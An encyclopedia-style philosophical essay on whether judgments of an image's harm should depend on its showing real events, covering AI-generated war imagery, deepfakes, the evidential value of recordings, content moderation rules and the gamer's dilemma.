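# Should judgments about the harm of an image depend on whether it shows real events?

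## What does it mean for an image to depict a real event?

Courts and newspaper editors have long decided which pictures of violence the public may see, and online platforms now do so on a far larger scale. Until a few years ago, nearly every realistic picture of a massacre was a photograph or film image of either a real killing or actors, and viewers could usually tell which from where it appeared, such as on a front page or in a cinema. AI image generators can now make realistic pictures from written descriptions, and a photograph of a massacre, a still from a film about one and a generated picture of one can look the same on a phone. Should the people and programs that judge images treat the three differently, and if so, why?

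The war that began with US and Israeli strikes on Iran on February 28, 2026 made this a practical problem within days. On the first day, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed around 170 people, by the Iranian authorities' count. Iran's foreign minister then posted a photograph of rows of small, fresh graves. Alimardani and Rigot's *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (2026) recounts that some opposition accounts called the photograph AI-generated, though it was authentic. Other people made the opposite mistake with a picture of parents bent over body bags. Many shared it, including the British MP Zarah Sultana, but a forensics expert told Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, that AI had made it. A third picture, of the wrecked school, was genuine, but for hours users who checked it with Grok, the AI model built into X, got the false answer that it was old. The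 European Broadcasting Union's *AI on the frontlines* describes that case and reports a March 4 remark by Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify that the war might already hold the record for viral AI-generated images and videos.

### Four facts behind "real or fake"

People called all three of the Minab pictures fake, but they meant different things by it. They claimed that no camera had taken the picture of the graves, and that the picture of the wrecked school was taken in Kabul in 2021. They claimed, correctly, that nobody had photographed the burial scene, although the strike behind it reportedly took place. An essay in the photography magazine Aperture calls the phrase "real photo" incoherent, since people use it both for pictures that no machine generated and for pictures that nobody edited to serve some purpose.

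The question of whether an image depicts a real event is clearer when we separate four facts. *Origin* is how someone made the image. *Event* is whether what it shows actually happened. *Presentation* is whether the person showing it presents it as fact or fiction. *Appearance* is whether it looks like a photograph.

Philosophers have argued longest about an image's origin. Gregory Currie, whose view the encyclopedia entry *Philosophy of Film* summarises, pointed out that the features of a photograph depend directly on the scene in front of the lens, while those of a painting depend on what the painter believes about the scene. A painter who wrongly thinks the dead man held a rifle will paint a rifle, whereas a camera records whatever was in his hand. Generated pictures don't fit neatly into either category. If a prompt names a particular person or thing, the output can resemble it whatever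 the user believes about it, and in that respect, as Magnus notes in *Generative AI and photographic transparency* (2023), the picture is like a photograph. But the likeness comes from older pictures the model was trained on, not from light that reached a sensor during the event.

A *recorded image* is a photograph or video that a camera captured from the event it shows, and a *generated image* is one that an AI model made wholly or mainly. These are the ends of a range, and some images fall between them. In January 2026 federal immigration agents shot Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, and an AI-enhanced frame from a genuine video of the shooting went viral. Pretti was holding a phone, but some users saw a weapon in the enhanced frame, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Most of that picture is a recording, but the software got the object in his hand wrong, and that was the detail that mattered most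 for judging the shooting. An image's *provenance* is its whole history: who or what made it, when, and how anyone altered it afterwards.

Knowing how an image was made does not establish whether the event it shows happened. A film still may be a genuine recording of actors playing people who die, but nobody died. The still is therefore an *invented image*, a picture of an event that did not happen, and so is a drawing or a generated picture of the same fictional scene. Conversely, an event can be real even if the footage of it is generated. In June 2025, Israel struck Evin prison in Tehran, and Iran's judiciary confirmed the attack. Israel's foreign minister shared a six-second video of the strike, which The New York Times, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD all used and later deleted. Fact-checkers at DW concluded that someone had most probably generated the video with the help of an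 old picture of the prison gate.

It seems best to judge whether an image depicts a real event by the particular scene it shows, not by the history around it. In a January 2026 open letter, *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (Gedenkstätten Hamburg, 2026), German memorial sites and archives protested against a surge of generated pictures of Nazi concentration camps. Some of the pictures showed prisoners reuniting with their liberators. The camps and the liberation were real, but the scenes were made up. A generated image can still reconstruct a real event if evidence about that event, such as a witness's account, determines what goes into the picture.

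Presentation mostly sits outside the frame, in the caption, the account and the page around the image, and anyone who reposts the file can change it. The designer Islam Nour makes AI artworks about the war in Gaza, one of them showing the release of the director of al-Shifa Hospital. Other people reposted many of his pictures with no mention of AI, as the Australian broadcaster SBS reports in *These viral images of the Hamas-Israel war aren't real. Does it matter?*

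Some pictures are published as neither fact nor fiction. In 2022 the Norwegian broadcaster NRK used a generated picture of power lines with a short news story about electricity prices, then replaced it with a stock photo when people noticed. According to Science Norway's *A photograph is not automatically either true or false*, the media scholar Liv Hausken saw no point in the swap and still sees none. Neither picture documented anything. Presenting a picture as fact can also combine two claims, that the event happened and that a camera recorded it, and a careful label can make the first while disclaiming the second.

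The last of the four is appearance, the only one that a viewer can judge from the picture alone. In *Photorealism versus photography* (2024), Hausken treats photorealism as a style, one that painters were already practising in the late 1960s, and photography as a kind of recording. She calls the first depiction and the second detection. An investigator can search a photograph of a bombed room for things nobody noticed at the time, such as a fragment of the weapon. A generated picture of the room may also show a fragment, but it does not record a real one.

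Photorealistic images are now easy to generate. In *Crafting Synthetic Realities*, Peng, Qian and colleagues (2024) found visible flaws in fewer than 9% of 3,643 photorealistic generated images posted on Instagram and Twitter in 2022 and 2023, and image models have improved a good deal since. People can also mistake real images for generated ones. Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced from northern Gaza, was raising money online for his family's food when people on Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation. Alimardani and Rigot write that his accusers pointed to the garbled English on his blanket, which is common on mass-produced textiles. The Aperture essay borrows the term "deep reals" for genuine recordings that look generated, such as videos of a tornado outbreak in Nebraska that many viewers found too perfect to believe.

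### One hospital ward, six pictures

Suppose a picture shows a hospital ward after an air strike, with bodies visible among the beds. It could be any of these:

| Version | Origin | Did the event happen? | Presentation | Looks like a photograph? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Press photograph | Camera, at the scene | Yes | As fact | Yes |
| B. Still from a feature film | Camera, pointed at actors | No | As fiction | Yes |
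| C. Generated picture posted as art for a novel | AI model | No | As fiction | Yes |
| D. The same generated picture posted as news | AI model | No | As fact | Yes |
| E. Photograph of another war posted as this one | Camera, at the scene | Yes, but elsewhere | As fact, about the wrong war | Yes |
| F. Generated picture built from survivors' testimony, and labelled so | AI model | Yes, on the survivors' account; the exact scene is a reconstruction | As fact about the event, openly not a recording | Yes |

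The last column is the same in all six cases, so anyone who judges by looks alone has to treat them all the same. C and D are the same file, so if D deserves removal and C does not, the reason has to be how the image is presented. B and C differ only in origin, and A and E differ only in whether the caption names the right war.

Most of these have close counterparts in the news. The counterpart to C is the art Weinstock discusses in *Memory, Ghosts and Trauma* (2025), photorealistic generated images that experiment with the documentary look and are not meant to deceive. The Minab burial picture is a D, though it apparently began with a milder purpose, since the account that posted the earliest copy Full Fact found said it had shared the image "symbolically". A D can also be used to deny suffering. After heavy rain flooded thousands of tents in Gaza in early November 2026, a generated picture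 of a film crew around a flooded tent circulated as proof that the media were staging the hardship, as Driver reports in *AI image attempts to cast doubt on Gaza flooding hardship*.

Version E doesn't require AI. Full Fact's *Video of 2020 market fire in UAE reshared as strike on Israel* (2026) describes one example. Its *Compilation video shared of 'US strikes on Iran' includes fake and old footage* (2026) examines a single video, supposedly of US strikes on Iran, that combined genuine clips from Lebanon and Gaza with fake ones. A moderator who had to give that video one verdict would be judging D and E together. It can also be uncertain whether an image belongs in A. People still dispute whether Robert Capa staged *The Falling Soldier*, his famous photograph from the Spanish Civil War. If he did, it belongs nearer to B, except that he presented it as fact.

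F is the least familiar of the six. In 2023 the Australian law firm Maurice Blackburn released *Exhibit A-i*, 134 generated pictures of life in Australia's offshore detention camps on Nauru and Manus Island, from which the authorities had largely barred photographers. According to ABA Journal's *Generative AI creates fake images that bring to life real stories*, designers used the image generator Midjourney to turn 32 witness statements, drawn from 300 hours of interviews, into draft pictures, then revised them with survivors until they matched the survivors' memories. Human Rights Myanmar says it uses generated images on its website because photographing abuses in Myanmar would endanger both the photographer and the people in the picture.

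A label can be unclear or get separated from its image. When the Guardian republished some of the *Exhibit A-i* pictures, it identified them as AI-generated, but its captions also called them "photographs" and carried camera icons. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, thought it was a mistake that nothing on the images themselves disclosed their origin. Without its caption, F becomes close to D, although the testimony behind it is no less true.

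### What a harm judgment decides, and who makes it

A *harm judgment* is a decision that an image is harmful enough to act on. The mildest action is a label, which adds information and leaves the picture in view. A warning screen hides the picture until the viewer clicks, an age restriction hides it from children, and removal hides it from everyone. A company that runs an image generator can also refuse to make the picture. Whoever is judging can combine these actions or leave the image alone. In their letter, the German memorials ask platforms to label all AI-generated content, to remove it when the poster breaks the labelling rule, and to stop accounts that spread distortions of history from earning money. Their demand for removal depends on how the picture is presented, specifically whether it lacks a label, and not on how much suffering it shows.

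Judges decide what the law forbids, and editors decide what they will print. Editors often rely on what suppliers tell them about an image. DW reports that the Dutch broadcaster RTL used AI-generated photos it had received through the news agency ANP. After ANP raised the alarm, RTL removed the photos and published an explanation of which ones it had removed and why. On platforms, staff write the rules, and human moderators and software apply them.

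A *generative image model* learns which visual patterns go with which words by training on a vast number of captioned pictures. Many of these models use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps, each bringing the image closer to the written request. The request is usually the model's only information about what to depict, so a prompt for a bombed ward produces a plausible ward rather than a particular one.

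An *image safety classifier* is a program that takes an image and returns a category or a score for harmful content, such as 0.93 for graphic violence. The platform chooses the score above which it hides or blocks an image. A classifier that receives only pixels must give C and D the same score.

A *vision-language model* takes images and text and answers in text. It can read an image's caption, so it has the information that separates C from D. It may still get the facts wrong, as Grok did about the school in Minab.

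### Two extreme answers

One possible answer is that whether the event was real never matters. A viewer sees the picture, and the six wards look the same to a child who scrolls past one of them. A judge often cannot find out where a picture came from, at least not in time to act. A *provenance-neutral rule*, which treats an image the same whatever technology made it, avoids that problem and gives nobody a reason to lie about how they made a picture. On this view, if bodies on a ward floor call for a warning screen, the film still needs one too.

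The opposite answer is that reality always matters. The bodies in A and E belong to real people, whose families may come across the picture, and the picture may be evidence of a crime. Nobody died to make B or C. Societies that would be appalled to see a real killing sold as entertainment still watch war films without much unease. Someone who holds this view would say this is consistent, because a picture of a death and a picture of a pretend death are different things, however alike they look. The view leaves open whether reality counts for or against showing an image. One person may want A hidden out of respect for the dead, and another may want it on every front page because the public ought to know. The view also leaves open which of the four facts "reality" refers to. The survivors' picture in F belongs with the novel illustration in C if images are sorted by origin, but with the press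 photograph in A if they are sorted by event.

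## Which harms of an image depend on the event having happened?

An image can do harm in several ways. Some of these harms require a real event, while for others it hardly matters whether the event happened. Both extreme answers overlook this difference because they treat the harm of an image as one thing.

### Harm in the making

When people are abused or killed in order to make an image, the harm depends on the event having happened, because it requires a real victim. The clearest cases are recordings of child abuse and of killings carried out for an audience. The filming is part of the crime, and anyone who pays for the recording or passes it on gives the next offender a reason to make another.

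Making a picture of a real death doesn't always cause harm. The press photographer in the bombed ward (version A) arrived after the strike, and not taking the picture would have saved nobody. People might criticize the photographer's behavior, such as getting in the medics' way, but they can't blame the photograph for the deaths.

Making an image can hurt people even if the event it shows never happened. An actor might break his neck on a film set, for example. A generated image involves no set or actors, but Fisher, Howard and Kira (2024), in *Moderating Synthetic Content*, mention other problems with the technology, including its environmental impact and the labour of people who review potentially harmful outputs during training. These problems come mostly from the model rather than from any one picture, so they apply about as much to a generated bowl of fruit as to a generated massacre.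 A model trained on recordings of real abuse is an exception, because its pictures depend on crimes that took place.

### Harm to the people shown

After 18-year-old Nikki Catsouras died in a car crash, two California Highway Patrol officers leaked photographs of the scene, which spread quickly online. Her father received emails that contained the photographs and mocked her death, according to the Digital Media Law Project. Her parents sued for invasion of privacy. *What's Wrong with Death Images?* lists similar cases in Britain, including the release of mortuary images of the footballer Emiliano Sala.

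An image can cause this harm without showing a real event, but showing one makes the harm worse. If someone had instead emailed her father a generated picture of the scene, it would still have been cruel, and he would presumably still have been hurt, because the picture would have been of his daughter. But he could have told himself that the crash didn't look like that. The leaked photographs also gave strangers true and intimate facts about how she died, which an invented picture can't disclose.

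The harm does require an identifiable real person, which is not one of the four facts. A generated picture of an event that never happened can still have a victim. *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (Rini and Cohen, 2022) describes deepfakes as misleading evidence of events that never took place, and examines the harm that such evidence does. In January 2024, intimate deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift drew 47 million views. Fisher and colleagues point out that such images can cause serious distress and damage a reputation even if they are widely known to be fake.

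Some people who want deepfakes made expect them to do harm even if nobody believes them. In 2018 a Reddit user asked for a fabricated sexual video of the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov, predicting that everyone would know it was fake but that his reputation would be ruined anyway. Nobody seems to have made the video. Rini takes the request as a sign that a deepfake needn't be believed to be effective (*Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, 2020).

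The ethicist Adrienne de Ruiter argues that a deepfake made without consent wrongs the person it depicts because it manipulates other people's impressions of them, which partly make up who they are in society. *Deepest Fakes* (2026), an article in the George Washington Law Review, quotes her term for this, "digital persona plagiarism". Her account doesn't require the event to be real, or even plausible. Still, Fisher and colleagues accept that an intimate deepfake is not quite the same breach of trust as genuine footage. That seems right, because a person whose real footage leaks has lost control of something private, as well as being misrepresented or humiliated.

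### Harm that works through viewers

A child who scrolls past one of the six hospital pictures is upset by what she sees and by what she believes it shows. If she mistakes the film still for news, it will upset her as news would. The event can affect her only through what she believes about it, and a false caption can produce the same belief as a true one. Experiments can test how much that belief matters.

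An image can create false beliefs because the event it shows did not happen, as with the generated ward posted as news (D). The photograph of another war (E) shows a real event but misleads people because its caption places that event in the wrong war. The picture built from survivors' testimony (F) would mislead people about its origin if it lost its label, though they might still learn something true about the attack. In each case, the harm comes from a mismatch between how the picture is presented and what it shows or how it was made.

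Other images do harm by attacking someone or by praising or encouraging violence. Fisher and colleagues discuss a generated picture, posted during the war in Gaza, of a city destroyed by explosions in the shape of a Star of David. They observe that a cartoon version could denigrate its target just as well, even though nobody would think it recorded a real event. How the person posting the picture uses it matters most, since people also share hateful images to condemn them. A drawing is enough to glorify a massacre, but a real event can add to the harm. Footage of an actual massacre gives admirers a particular killer to celebrate and shows imitators that the attack can be done.

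Sorted by the four facts, with a column for real people, the harms look like this:

| Kind of harm | Origin | Event | Presentation | Appearance | Real person needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in making the image | A recording, or a picture derived from one | Something harmful must have happened in front of the camera | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Yes, as the victim |
| Harm to people shown and their families | Any | Not needed, but makes it worse | Can make it better or worse; a label doesn't remove it | The person must be recognisable | Yes, and identifiable |
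| Distress to viewers | Matters only through belief | Matters only through belief | Shapes the belief | Matters directly | No |
| False belief | Matters if the picture passes as a recording | The harm arises when the event did not happen as presented | Essential | Makes the claim more convincing | No |
| Denigration, glorification, encouragement | Any | Not needed, but can add force | Essential | Matters little | No; the target can be a group |

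Only harm done in making the image strictly requires a real event. That may not seem enough to explain why many people feel strongly that watching a recorded death is a different kind of act from watching a staged one, even when making the recording harmed nobody and no relative will ever find out who watched it.

### Do we see the dead in a photograph?

The painter Gerhard Richter thought that a painting of a murder was of no interest at all, but that "a photograph of a murder fascinates everyone". In *Photographs Are Not Transparent*, Cohen and Meskin use the remark as an epigraph to their discussion of a famous explanation of this difference.

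Kendall Walton argues in *Transparent Pictures* (1984) that photographs are transparent, meaning that we see things through them. When we look at old family photographs, he writes, "we see, quite literally, our dead relatives themselves". He does not mean that we have an impression of seeing them, or that the photograph is a substitute for them. On his view, cameras are aids to vision that let us see into the past, just as mirrors let us see around corners and telescopes let us see distant things.

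Cohen and Meskin set out Walton's two reasons. The first is that a photograph depends directly on the scene, as ordinary sight does. Currie also pointed out that a painting does not. The second is that people who confuse two things in photographs tend to do so because the things really are alike, as they do in ordinary life. Someone might mix up twins in a photograph or across a street. Someone reading a report, by contrast, could misread "tomb" as "bomb", though the two objects are nothing alike.

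Applied to the hospital ward, this means that someone who looks at the press photograph sees people who died there. The film still is also a photograph, so its viewer sees real people too, but they are actors lying on the floor of a set, and the viewer only imagines their deaths. Someone who looks at the generated picture sees nobody, however convincing the faces are. Someone who looks at the photograph of another war sees that war's dead, regardless of the caption.

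Walton's thesis fits the intuition that someone who watches a recording of a killing is a kind of witness to it, while someone who watches a war film isn't. It also helps explain why a family like the Catsourases might say that strangers are looking at their daughter, not just at a picture of her.

Few philosophers accept that we literally see the dead in photographs. When you see a cup, you normally also learn where it is in relation to you, but a photograph of a cup doesn't give you that information. Currie and Noël Carroll concluded from this that seeing through photographs isn't really seeing. Walton replied that someone who looks at a carnation through a long series of mirrors surely sees it, despite having no idea which direction it is in.

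Cohen and Meskin think that reply defeats the objection as Currie and Carroll put it, because they made seeing depend on what the viewer knows or believes, and a confused person can lose a belief and still see. Cohen and Meskin therefore apply the requirement to the visual process instead, proposing that you see something only if the process is a reliable source of information about where the thing is relative to you. Mirrors generally meet this requirement, even if a confused viewer can't use the information, but photographs don't, because the picture of the ward looks the same whether you hold it in the next street or on another continent. By this test, photographs, films and videos are not transparent.

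Philosophers still debate Walton's claim. *Some Photographic Images Are Transparent* (Moon 2018) defends part of it against the objection from location, and *Seeing Through Photographs* (2021) defends the thesis itself, arguing that photography has all the essential properties of transparent materials. Edwin Martin pointed out that footprints and seismograph readings are as mechanical as photographs, yet nobody sees an earthquake through a seismogram. Walton replied in *Looking Again through Photographs*. The requirement about mistakes seems useful against this objection, since two seismograms can look confusingly alike even when the places that shook look nothing alike.

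Whether looking at a photograph counts as seeing its subject probably doesn't matter much for judging harm. Nobody's unease about watching a recorded execution comes from not knowing which direction it happened in. Cohen and Meskin grant that photographs are reliable sources of other kinds of information, which is enough here. The picture of the ward depends on how those particular people died, so whoever studies it can learn about their deaths. Even if this isn't "seeing", it gives the viewer a connection to the dead that a fiction film doesn't.

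Transparency also can't explain how distressed a viewer will be, because it concerns the viewer's relation to the person shown. A viewer who mistakes a skilful film scene for footage of a real killing may be horrified although, on Walton's view, she has seen nobody die. Another viewer who mistakes real footage for a film scene has seen somebody die and may feel little. Nor can transparency explain whether the viewer's relation to the person shown is a bad one. A war crimes investigator and someone who collects execution videos for fun may watch the same death. Because the death is real, both need a justification for watching it, and the investigator has a good one.

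### When recordings stop settling arguments

Because a photograph depends on its scene, it is also good evidence, and one image can harm the value of others as evidence. Don Fallis's *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) explains how, using a technical notion of information. A signal carries the information that a claim is true if the signal is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The bigger the difference, the more information the signal carries. How much information a video of a massacre carries therefore depends on how much more likely such a video would be to turn up if the massacre had happened than if it hadn't.

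Suppose, for illustration, that a rumoured massacre has a 10% chance of being real. If it is real, there is a 50% chance that a convincing video will appear. If it isn't, the chance is only 1%, because faking a video is hard. A person who sees such a video should then be about 85% confident that the massacre happened. If image generation makes faking easier and raises the 1% to 25%, she should be only about 18% confident. If it raises the 1% to 50%, the video would be no evidence either way, and her confidence should stay at 10%.

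*Deepest Fakes* argues that as fakes become more common, all videos carry less information, including truthful ones. Posting the generated image of a ward as news therefore also harms the photographer who was in a real ward and the patients whose deaths that photographer recorded. How much it harms them depends on how real it looks, because a false video does little damage of this kind if viewers can tell that it is false.

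Regina Rini argues that most of what we know comes from testimony, which we can rely on partly because liars and fools get a bad reputation. Recordings also help keep testimony reliable, so Rini calls them an "epistemic backstop". Sometimes they correct a particular lie. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, until he had to hand over a tape of himself ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. In 2018 a senior official in Japan's Finance Ministry denied sexually harassing a reporter, but she had recorded him on her phone, and he soon resigned.

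Rini thinks the more important effect of recordings occurs even when nobody plays them. People speak more carefully about public events because they know somebody may have been filming.

She worries less that people will believe deepfakes than that they will learn to distrust every recording. If Nixon could have claimed that someone had synthesised his voice, even people who rejected the excuse would have learned from the dispute that a tape no longer settles the matter. After enough disputes like that, people would treat a recording as one more piece of testimony, about as authoritative as a painting and only as reliable as whoever made it is reputed to be. Recordings would then no longer deter people from giving false testimony.

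But photographers have been faking pictures for well over a century, and people still rely on testimony. Rini replies, among other things, that moving images grip people more than stills do, and that machine learning makes it easy for forgers to answer a challenge. If someone doubts a recording and asks for a second from another angle, a forger can now supply that too.

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron had already called this advantage to wrongdoers the *liar's dividend*. As the public learns that video and audio can be convincingly faked, people caught on genuine recordings can escape accountability by calling them deepfakes. The photograph of the Minab graves that Alimardani and Rigot discuss is a recent case of real evidence dismissed in this way. In an older case from Gabon, President Ali Bongo had not appeared in public for months after a stroke when a video of him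 came out in late 2018. Some opponents said it was a deepfake. Rini notes that this now seems unlikely, since Bongo later reappeared, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup attempt.

Neither case quite fits the definition. Bongo's opponents weren't trying to escape blame for anything on the tape, and there is no sign that the opposition accounts that dismissed the graves had any part in the strike. Apparently, anyone who would prefer the recording to be false can benefit from the dividend.

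Some philosophers are less worried, and *Deepest Fakes* discusses two of them at length. Joshua Habgood-Coote argues that trust in photographs rested on the norms of documentary photographers, who treated manipulation as misconduct and punished it, and never on photographs being hard to fake. He expects similar norms for video. Keith Raymond Harris argues that a video's power as evidence comes partly from its source, so people can stay sceptical of unknown sources and still trust those they have reason to trust.

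According to the article, these remedies fail in court. Litigants aren't professional photographers with a reputation to protect, they have strong motives to cheat, and nobody can punish an undetectable fake. Asking for proof that a video is authentic doesn't help either if a true video differs from a false one only in whether the event happened, because that is what the video was supposed to prove. This argument assumes that fakes are perfect, plentiful and free, and that opponents don't trust each other at all. People reading the news usually face better conditions, and Harris's advice is sound for them.

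However, a viewer who trusts a video because of who supplied it is treating the video as testimony, which is the demotion that Rini fears. News organisations can cope with this, except when they are fooled themselves, as RTL was by the pictures it got through its agency. Someone like Saeed Ismail, who has a phone, a hungry family and no reputation, can't. People used to believe pictures like his with little or no other evidence, but now strangers on Bluesky can dismiss them.

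### The case for ignoring the technology

Fisher and colleagues argue that platforms should not have stricter rules for generated images, even if those images do a lot of damage to recordings. They say a ban on all synthetic content would be unenforceable and would remove valuable work along with the harmful. They also reject special rules for removing synthetic content.

Suppose one user makes up and posts a sentence claiming that geologists at Berkeley recommend eating at least one small rock a day, and another posts the identical sentence copied from a language model. Neither says where it came from. Readers are as likely to believe one post as the other, and as likely to take it as a joke, so any harmful results will be the same. Moderators are concerned with how people interpret a post and what effects it has, and how the sentence was produced changes neither. A rule that treats the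 two posts differently is therefore arbitrary.

Fisher and colleagues apply the same point to images and sound. Fake audio of a politician discussing electoral fraud threatens an election equally whether a model or a good mimic supplied the voice. They also argue that a platform that respects free speech should remove a post only if the person had a duty not to post it, and that the duty not to post hateful or recklessly false material is the same whatever tool the person used.

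This argument applies only when the audience doesn't know the origin. A label can change what a post means. Once people know that the audio of the politician is generated, they may hear it as satire or as a failed attempt at deception, and there may be no reason left to remove it. A label helps much less if the image does harm by attacking a person or a group. An intimate deepfake labeled "AI-generated" still humiliates the woman it shows, and a contemptuous picture of an ethnic group is still contemptuous.

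This is a good argument about an image's origin, which can't affect viewers' reactions if they don't know it, but it doesn't apply to whether the event happened. Take two posts that look identical, each with a picture of a bombed ward and a caption that says the bombing happened yesterday. One is a press photograph of a real bombing, and the other is a generated picture of a bombing that never happened. Viewers who can't tell them apart will react in the same way, but those who saw the generated picture will now believe something false. That matters a good deal if they sign a petition or join a militia because of it. Fisher and colleagues don't deny any of this. They want platforms to apply their ordinary misinformation rules, which requires asking what happened.

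The person in an image usually knows whether it is real, even if the audience can't tell. A woman who finds an intimate video of herself online, for example, generally knows whether it is a recording. Viewers may treat her the same way in both cases, but if the video is real, she has been exposed as well as humiliated, and she may have been abused when it was made. The claim that identical posts have identical effects is therefore true of viewers but not of her, and a comparison that counts only the audience's response leaves out the difference. This difference also depends on the event, so it doesn't justify rules that single out the technology.

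How an image was made is still useful evidence of whether the event happened. A moderator deciding whether the bombed ward is news or invention would want to know that a model made the picture, because that makes the scene less likely to have taken place. The moderator can use that clue and still apply a rule that doesn't mention AI. Fisher and colleagues say that moderation should be "blind to creation technologies", which is too strong if it means that moderators should ignore such clues. They can't mean it quite that broadly, since they commend labels for synthetic content, which treat identical pictures differently because of their origin. They support these labels because audiences have an interest in knowing the source of what they see. Their case for neutrality is best read as an argument about what platforms should remove.

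A model can produce thousands of pictures in the afternoon it takes a mimic to fake one politician, so perhaps generated content needs special rules even if each item is no worse than its handmade equivalent. Fisher and colleagues consider the extreme view that generative AI is such a "firehose" of harmful material that platforms should ban generated content and accept the loss of the good. They call this premature, since they think it unlikely that legitimate uses must be sacrificed, and platforms couldn't reliably detect what they had banned. A milder worry is that a flood of individually harmless pictures could distort people's view of the world. Fisher and colleagues reply that genuine material can do this too. Someone who sees only authentic videos of students protesting angrily will get a distorted idea of students. Platforms should choose responsibly what they show people, whether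 it is genuine or generated.

That is a sufficient answer to a ban, but a weaker answer to Fallis. He argues that a realistic fake lowers the value of every other recording, which a comparison of two posts misses because it holds the rest of the world fixed. Fisher and colleagues could fairly reply that a handmade fake does the same damage as a generated one, so the rule should be against passing off fakes as recordings, however they are made. But if nearly all the fakes come from models, nearly all the enforcement should target generated images. A platform might check realistic pictures of breaking news first, or slow down accounts that post hundreds of them a day, without changing its standard for what counts as deception. Scale is a good reason for these measures, but not for taking down the novelist's generated image of a ward (C), openly posted as fiction, while leaving up a film still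 that shows the same thing.

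## Can a picture of something that never happened be wrong in itself?

The generated picture of a ward that illustrates a novel (C) shows no real deaths or real people, and readers know that it is fiction. If making or enjoying such a picture is still wrong, the reason can't be that someone on the ward was harmed. Philosophers have debated this mostly using the example of video games, where players commit fictional violence instead of just looking at it.

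### The gamer's dilemma

Most people agree that murder is wrong, but murder in a computer game hardly bothers anyone. Nobody dies, so killing a character may seem no worse than taking a pawn in chess. Luck (2009), in *The gamer's dilemma*, asks whether the same goes for a game that simulates child abuse. No child suffers in that game either, yet many people who happily play shooting games would find it abhorrent. Ulbricht (2023) sets out the puzzle as three claims:

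1. Virtual murder is morally permissible.
2. Virtual child molestation is morally forbidden.
3. There is no relevant moral difference between the two.

Each claim is plausible, but the three cannot all be true. The third seems true because real murder and real child abuse are wrong mainly because of what they do to the victim, and neither game has a victim.

The gamer's dilemma is a weak argument for tolerating virtual child abuse. Someone who is surer that virtual child abuse is wrong than that virtual murder is acceptable can just as well conclude that both are wrong. But anyone who wants to accept virtual murder and still condemn virtual child abuse needs a better defence of the shooting game than "it isn't real", because the virtual abuse isn't real either.

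### Effects and attitudes

The games may affect conduct differently. Perhaps people who play at abusing children become more likely to abuse them, while people who shoot soldiers on a screen don't become more likely to kill. That would be a good reason to forbid one game and allow the other, but it requires evidence about both games, which is hard to get. Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent*, notes that researchers have found it notoriously difficult to establish a causal link between consuming pornography and harm. Even strong evidence would show only that the game is dangerous, not that it is wrong in itself. On this account, a player whom the game didn't affect would have done nothing wrong, and most people would disagree.

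According to Ulbricht, most replies to the dilemma instead hold that a virtual act can express something immoral even if the act isn't immoral by itself. A player who shoots the guards in a spy game usually does so to finish the level, as a chess player takes pieces to win. It is hard to imagine anyone playing at child abuse for the score. Someone who does it presumably enjoys the abuse as abuse, and that is a bad thing to enjoy even in imagination. Indulging the enjoyment may also strengthen it.

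This account doesn't divide murder from child abuse as neatly as the dilemma requires. Some players torture bystanders only because they find it funny, while a serious film about child abuse can horrify its audience. On this account, then, some virtual killing is wrong and some depictions of abuse are permissible, depending only on what each work invites people to enjoy. It also follows that the fault often lies with the viewer rather than the picture. A moderator who receives only the file can't see anyone's attitude, although a picture's composition often makes clear what response it is meant to produce.

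Coghlan and Cox, in *Between death and suffering*, look for the difference between virtual murder and virtual child molestation in what players imagine and feel. Montefiore and Luck, in *The repugnant resolution*, summarise the proposal as the claim that self-repugnance is a fitting response to committing virtual child molestation but not virtual murder, and that this indicates which act is permissible. Coghlan (2025), in *Integrity and the Gamer's Dilemma*, later connects self-repugnance with integrity and virtue ethics.

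The proposal risks being circular. Self-repugnance is fitting only if the person has done something repugnant, and whether he has is the point in dispute. Its defenders could reply that people often recognise that an emotion is fitting before they can justify it, as with fear of a snarling dog. That is fair, but it makes the emotion evidence that the act is wrong, not an explanation of why. A player who lingered over a murdered character's pain might also reasonably be repelled by himself.

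### Images that demean a group

Christopher Bartel bases his answer on the material rather than the player. According to *The Gamer's Dilemma*, a commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he suggests that virtual child abuse is an instance of child pornography, while virtual murder is not. This supports a moral distinction between the two only if there is something wrong with child pornography made without real children.

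According to Benn, Neil Levy argued in 2002 that virtual child pornography harms women by sexualising inequality. On this view, material that makes inequality arousing helps to keep women subordinate, and no sexual relation is less equal than an adult's abuse of a child. Stephanie Patridge objects that this explains the wrong only indirectly, because it concerns what such images do to women, while people who object to them are mainly thinking of children.

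Patridge's own account relies on what she calls *incorrigible social meaning*. Some images have a meaning in a particular society that nobody who understands that society can reasonably dismiss by saying it's only a game. The philosopher John Corvino gives an example from a university in the American South, where a fraternity with a whites-only membership held an annual "Old South Ball" and hired black students to pose as slaves. Nobody was enslaved, and the students agreed to pose and were well paid. Most people on campus still thought that everyone involved had failed to take slavery seriously. They objected to what the scene meant to living people whose ancestors had been slaves, and the students' consent didn't remove that objection.

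A game that offers the sexual abuse of children as entertainment is plausibly a case of the same thing, since many real children suffer that abuse. But so is a game in which the player lynches black characters for points, which is virtual murder, so Patridge's account doesn't permit all virtual murder. This may be a defect in a solution to Luck's puzzle, but it seems to be a strength in an account of images, because the account picks out the violent pictures that many people do find objectionable. The account is hard to apply without local knowledge, because a moderator who doesn't know the history behind a picture may not see what is wrong with it.

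### Doubts about the intuitions

The dilemma may be hard to solve because the reactions behind it are unreliable. Ali (2015), in *A new solution to the gamer's dilemma*, argues that people react without considering the context in which a game presents an act. He thinks that, in context, some virtual murders are impermissible and some virtual acts of paedophilia are permissible, so neither of the first two claims always holds.

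It is also unclear how widely people share the reactions. In *An empirical investigation of the Gamer's Dilemma*, Formosa, Montefiore and colleagues (2024) noted that nobody had checked, and ran a survey experiment. Their respondents considered both virtual murder and virtual child molestation morally unacceptable. Hemmingsen thinks this result weakens the dilemma but doesn't remove it. That seems right, because two acts can both be unacceptable while one is far worse, and that difference would still need explaining.

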